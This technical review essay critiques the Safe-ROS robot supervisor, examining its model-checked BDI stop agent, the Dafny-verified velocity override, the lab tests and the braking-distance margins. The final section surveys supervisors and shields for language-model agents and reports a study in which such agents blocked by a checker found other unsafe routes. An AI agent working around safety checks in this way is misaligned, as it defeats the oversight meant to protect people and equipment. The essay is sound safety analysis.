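1. A Java program outside ROS receives each lidar scan over a network connection and finds the shortest distance in it.
2. If that distance is below 0.05 metres, the program creates the percept `too_close`.
3. The agent comes to believe `too_close` and selects its only plan.
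4. The plan's action, `stop_moving`, sends the message "true" to a ROS node that sits between the planner and the motors.
5. This node normally passes the planner's velocity commands on unchanged. After a "true" message, it sends zero velocity instead.

This is the whole agent program, apart from its name:

```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

The Java program acts as an abstraction engine, and two of its details affect safety. A lidar measures distance from itself, not from the edge of the robot. If the lidar sits 20 cm behind the front bumper, the robot hits a wall long before the reading falls to 5 cm. The function that extracts the shortest distance may correct for this, but the paper doesn't include its code. The percept also signals danger, as an "unsafe" percept would in the cruise-control car, so the robot keeps driving if the lidar fails or the network connection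 drops. A `clear` percept, with a plan that stops the robot whenever the percept disappears, would avoid this if the Java program withdrew `clear` when scans stopped arriving.

### What the AJPF check covers

Benjumea and colleagues wrote the requirement in FRET's structured English, where "immediately" became "eventually", and translated the result into AJPF's language:

```
[] (B(agilex_agent, too_close) -> <> B(agilex_agent, stopped))
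```

AJPF verified this property in 2025, on unspecified hardware. But the agent adds the belief `stopped` itself, right after sending the `stop_moving` command, and no sensor confirms that the robot has stopped. If a programmer deleted `stop_moving` from the plan, the agent would still add `stopped` and the property would still hold.

A failed command would not be detected either, because the agent would drop the failed step and then record that the robot has stopped. The printed Java code also reports success as soon as it hands over the message, whether or not the message arrives.

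The agent also never removes `stopped`, so after the robot stops for its first obstacle and drives off again, the agent still believes that the robot has stopped. From then on the property is true whatever the agent does, so proving it doesn't show that the agent will stop the robot for the second obstacle.

The check may not have tested the property at all. The verification environment printed in the paper makes one random choice, whether to supply the percept `stopped`. It does not supply `too_close`, and nothing in the agent program adds that belief. With this environment alone, the property would be vacuously true, and AJPF would pass even an agent with no plans. The listing is an excerpt, so the full code may supply `too_close` elsewhere. The paper doesn't give the number of states or describe a faulty version that failed the check, either of which would help show whether the property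 was tested. An engineer could find out by using AJPF to try to prove `[] ~B(agilex_agent, too_close)`, which should fail if the agent can ever believe `too_close`.

The property is almost certainly true, and the program is small enough to check by hand. When the agent comes to believe `too_close`, its only plan applies because the guard is always true, and the plan's second step adds `stopped`. A model checker adds little for one plan with two steps, but it would be more useful for a supervisor with several rules that could interrupt each other.

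### Checking the override in Dafny

The stop also depends on the Python node between the planner and the motors. Benjumea and colleagues modelled its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer gives each method a contract, which can state what must be true before the method runs (`requires`), what it may change (`modifies`) and what must be true afterwards (`ensures`). Dafny turns the code and its contracts into logical formulas, which Z3, an automatic theorem prover, tries to prove. If Z3 cannot prove one, Dafny reports an error.

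The main method, with simpler names, looks like this:

```
method forward(command: Velocity) returns (out: Velocity)
  ensures  stop_requested ==> out == Velocity(0, 0, 0)
  ensures !stop_requested ==> out == command
{
  if stop_requested { out := Velocity(0, 0, 0); }
  else              { out := command; }
}
```

Here `==>` means "implies" and `!` means "not". If a stop has been requested, the first branch runs and the output is zero, as the first `ensures` line requires. The second line holds automatically because its condition is false. If no stop has been requested, the second branch runs and satisfies the second line, and the first line holds automatically. Dafny treats the command as an unknown value, so the proof covers every possible velocity.

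Dafny 3.4.4 automatically proved this contract and two others on a Mac with an M2 Pro processor. The other two are that the node starts with no stop requested and that an incoming stop message sets `stop_requested` to the message's value.

These proofs cover a handwritten model, but the robot runs the Python program. The model omits message passing and represents velocity as three integers, whereas a ROS velocity command has six floating-point numbers. Someone still has to compare the two programs. Generating the running code from the checked model narrows this gap. BehaVerify, a behaviour-tree tool by Serbinowska and colleagues, can generate such code in Python or Haskell.

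The modelled node also delays stopping the robot. A stop message changes `stop_requested` but sends nothing to the motors. The node sends a zero-velocity command only when the planner's next command arrives. If the planner crashed just after commanding 0.5 metres per second, the node would never send a zero, and the robot would stop only if its motor controller timed out. Benjumea and colleagues describe the proved property as covering "current and new velocity commands", but the contracts cover only new ones. The Python code may send a zero immediately, but the proof would neither require this nor rule it out.

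### Starting again

According to the paper, the node resumes forwarding commands when no new stop signals arrive. In the Dafny model, it resumes only after a "false" message, but the printed Java code sends only "true". A robot that followed the model would therefore not move again after its first stop.

If the Python node instead resumes after a period without stop messages, the problem is worse, because the robot could start moving again with the obstacle still 5 cm away. The agent's plan runs only when the belief `too_close` is added, so the agent sends one stop message, not one for every scan. The printed Java method also adds `too_close` without removing it. If the full code does the same, a second obstacle would not trigger a stop message. The simulated robot did stop several times, so either the full code deals with this or the researchers reset the system between stops.

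Two plans would make the restart explicit:

```
+too_close : {B too_close}  <- stop_moving;
-too_close : {~B too_close} <- allow_moving;
```

The new action `allow_moving` would send the "false" message that the Dafny model expects, provided that the Java program withdraws `too_close` when the obstacle has gone. The requirement could then refer to the command itself:

```
[] (B(agilex_agent, too_close) ->
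      <> (D(agilex_agent, stop_moving) || ~B(agilex_agent, too_close)))
```

`D` refers to the agent's most recent action, so after each `allow_moving` the formula requires a new stop command if a new obstacle stays close. An agent that only recorded having stopped, or that responded only to its first obstacle, would violate the formula. Satisfying it still wouldn't show that the wheels had stopped turning. For that, the agent would need a percept based on measured speed.

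### Simulation and laboratory tests

Evidence that the real robot stops comes from testing. Benjumea and colleagues first ran the system in the Gazebo simulator, in a model of a nuclear waste store. The robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its start. It came too close to walls and objects so often that the researchers adjusted the planner to avoid risky areas. The agent still intervened several times after this change.

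They then ran the physical robot among cones and barrels in a laboratory at the University of Manchester. They moved some obstacles from their positions on the robot's map before the run and others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold.

These tests cover the links that both proofs leave out, from the lidar to the Java program and from the Python node to the wheels. But the paper doesn't report the number of trials, the speeds or the final distances, so readers can't tell how much room was left. There is also some doubt about the threshold, because the paper says the simulated agent stops the robot "before reaching the safety threshold", which is impossible if the agent reacts only when the distance falls below 5 cm.

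The researchers call the work a proof of concept and plan to inject faults deliberately and run larger trials. A project proposed at the University of Manchester would build a simulated copy of the laboratory and run Safe-ROS in it on a simulated Scout Mini. If time allows, the project would also compare the simulated robot with the physical one.

### Can a robot stop within 5 cm?

Whether 5 cm is enough depends on the robot's speed, its braking and the delay before it brakes. At speed v, with delay t and deceleration a, the robot needs this much room for a stationary obstacle:

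d = v·t + v²/2a

The paper gives none of these values. If the robot slows at 1 metre per second squared and there is no delay, it can stop within 5 cm only from speeds below about 0.32 metres per second, a slow walk.

| Delay | Highest speed at which 5 cm is enough | Room needed at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.32 m/s | 12.5 cm |
| 0.1 s | 0.23 m/s | 17.5 cm |
| 0.2 s | 0.17 m/s | 22.5 cm |
| 0.5 s | 0.09 m/s | 37.5 cm |

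At 0.5 metres per second, the robot travels the entire 5 cm during a delay of a tenth of a second and hits the obstacle before it begins to brake. Both proofs would still be correct. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot, even an instant stop may not prevent contact.

The agent's reasoning probably accounts for little of the delay. *Embedding Autonomous Agents in Resource-Constrained Robotic Platforms* (Halakou, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for an unverified AgentSpeak agent on a Pololu 3pi+ 2040, a two-wheeled robot with a small RP2040 microcontroller. Updating beliefs took 0.004 milliseconds on average and selecting a plan took 0.024. Carrying out the plan, which included reading sensors and driving the motors, took 197 milliseconds on average and 3.7 seconds at worst. Safe-ROS will reason more slowly, because Gwendolen runs in a Java interpreter and the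 AgentSpeak agent was compiled to C++. The Safe-ROS agent's action only sends a message, so it shouldn't hold up the agent for long. The larger delays are probably the wait for the next scan, the messages between programs and the response of the motors, all of which would need to be measured.

A better threshold would grow with speed. At 0.5 metres per second with a 0.1-second delay, the threshold for `too_close` should be at least 17.5 cm, plus a margin for sensor error. Only the Java program would have to change, because neither the agent program nor its proof contains a distance. However, the Java program would need a reliable speed estimate, and in Safe-ROS that estimate comes from the unverified navigation software.

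*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a supervisor based on a model of the robot's motion. The controllers learn by trial and error, and a *shield* allows only actions permitted by the model, which has been proved safe. The model is the same kind as the KeYmaera model of two cars. A tool called ModelPlex turns such a model into a monitor that checks whether a proposed action is allowed in the current state. If it isn't, a fallback action replaces it. The proof includes braking distance, so nobody has to choose a threshold separately. The guarantee depends on the real robot moving as the model does.

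### Shared parts and bad places to stop

A supervisor should not fail for the same reason as the system it watches. Benjumea and colleagues intend the agent and the navigation software to use separate computers and sensors, but the prototype puts them on the same hardware. They are partly independent because the agent runs in Java outside ROS, while the navigation software is in Python and C++. But both rely on the same lidar and the same package that flattens its measurements. If that package discards points above a certain height, neither the planner nor the agent can detect a shelf that overhangs above it. An overloaded computer could also slow both down just when the robot needs to brake.

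Neither the operating system nor Docker, which runs parts of the system, has been verified to functional safety standards. The researchers add that UK nuclear operators or regulators would have to accept the verification tools, AJPF and Dafny, before anyone could deploy the robot.

They also point out that stopping is not always safe. A robot that halts beside a strong radiation source may be damaged, and one that halts in a doorway may block people's way out. Safe-ROS does not define a safe place or a recovery procedure.

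A legged robot has to keep its balance even when standing still. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a stop function for a G1 humanoid. When someone crosses a light curtain or presses an emergency button, a safety-rated computer sends a wireless stop message, and the robot's walking software brings it to a balanced halt. The robot also stops if it loses the connection, which the printed Safe-ROS code does not provide for. But the stop relies on the same walking software that it is meant to restrain, and the onboard computer that receives the message is not safety-rated. A supervisor on a wheeled robot depends much less on the controller because it can stop the robot by setting the speed to zero.

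Benjumea and colleagues admit that a hardware cut-off could replace their agent, since the agent only stops the robot. ROS 2 also has a standard package for this, described on the ROS Index page *Nav2 Collision Monitor*. Its node uses sensor data, bypassing the planners, to prevent collisions at the emergency-stop level. A BDI agent becomes worthwhile when the supervisor has to choose between responses or carry one out in several steps.

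As a planned extension, Benjumea, Dennis and Farrell (2025) propose in *Towards Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Robots* that the agent should be able to send the robot back to a door. The Safe-ROS paper suggests storing waypoints inside the safety system for a verified module to follow. Such an agent would have real decisions for AJPF to check, such as what to do when an obstacle blocks the way to the door. But following waypoints requires knowing where the robot is, and the supervisor was not supposed to trust the robot's localisation. The safety system would therefore need its own way of finding the robot's position, and separate evidence that it works.

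### Supervising learned controllers and language models

The same agent could supervise a neural network, because the agent's program never refers to the controller's internal workings. Benjumea and colleagues allow for neural networks in the supervised part of their architecture, but the software they tested uses conventional planning and localisation. No publication from 2025 or 2026 appears to report tests of a model-checked BDI agent supervising a learned controller. The closest work is the design proposed in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, which restricts learning to narrow tasks such as recognising objects in images.

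Most recent work that combines BDI agents with language models puts the model inside the agent. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes ChatBDI, in which a language model updates the beliefs and selects the intentions of an agent based on Jason. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, report the first phase of a similar project. They hope that explicit beliefs and commitments will keep a language model's outputs consistent with each other and with its original goal.

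This could make the model more consistent, but the rules of the language would no longer determine which intention comes next, which is what makes a Gwendolen program checkable. A checker would have to allow for any answer the model might give, and could then prove few useful requirements. Such an agent needs its own supervisor. In *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields*, Ferrando and Cardoso propose shields for BDI agents in general. These shields respond to other agents' actions as well as the agent's own.

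Other researchers supervise language models without using BDI. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reviews several such systems for robots. Safety Chip translates rules from ordinary language into temporal logic and removes any proposed action that would break them. RoboGuard uses a trusted language model to turn general safety rules into temporal logic for the current situation, then builds a controller that follows these rules while staying as close as possible to the original plan.

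Checking an agent against a safety rule depends on translating the rule correctly into a formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safety for language-model agents. On one benchmark that used a formal language for planning problems, 25% to 34% of the models' translations had the right meaning. In Safe-ROS, people wrote the formula, which is practical for one rule that never changes, but their translation also lost some of the meaning because it left out the word "immediately".

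The review also shows why the number of unsafe actions a supervisor blocks is a poor measure of success. In a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, and this one comes from a single study outside robotics. Similarly, if a robot's planner keeps steering towards a wall and the agent keeps stopping it, the inspection never finishes, even though every intervention is correct. Benjumea and colleagues reduced such stops by adjusting the planner, but they don't report how many missions the robot completed.
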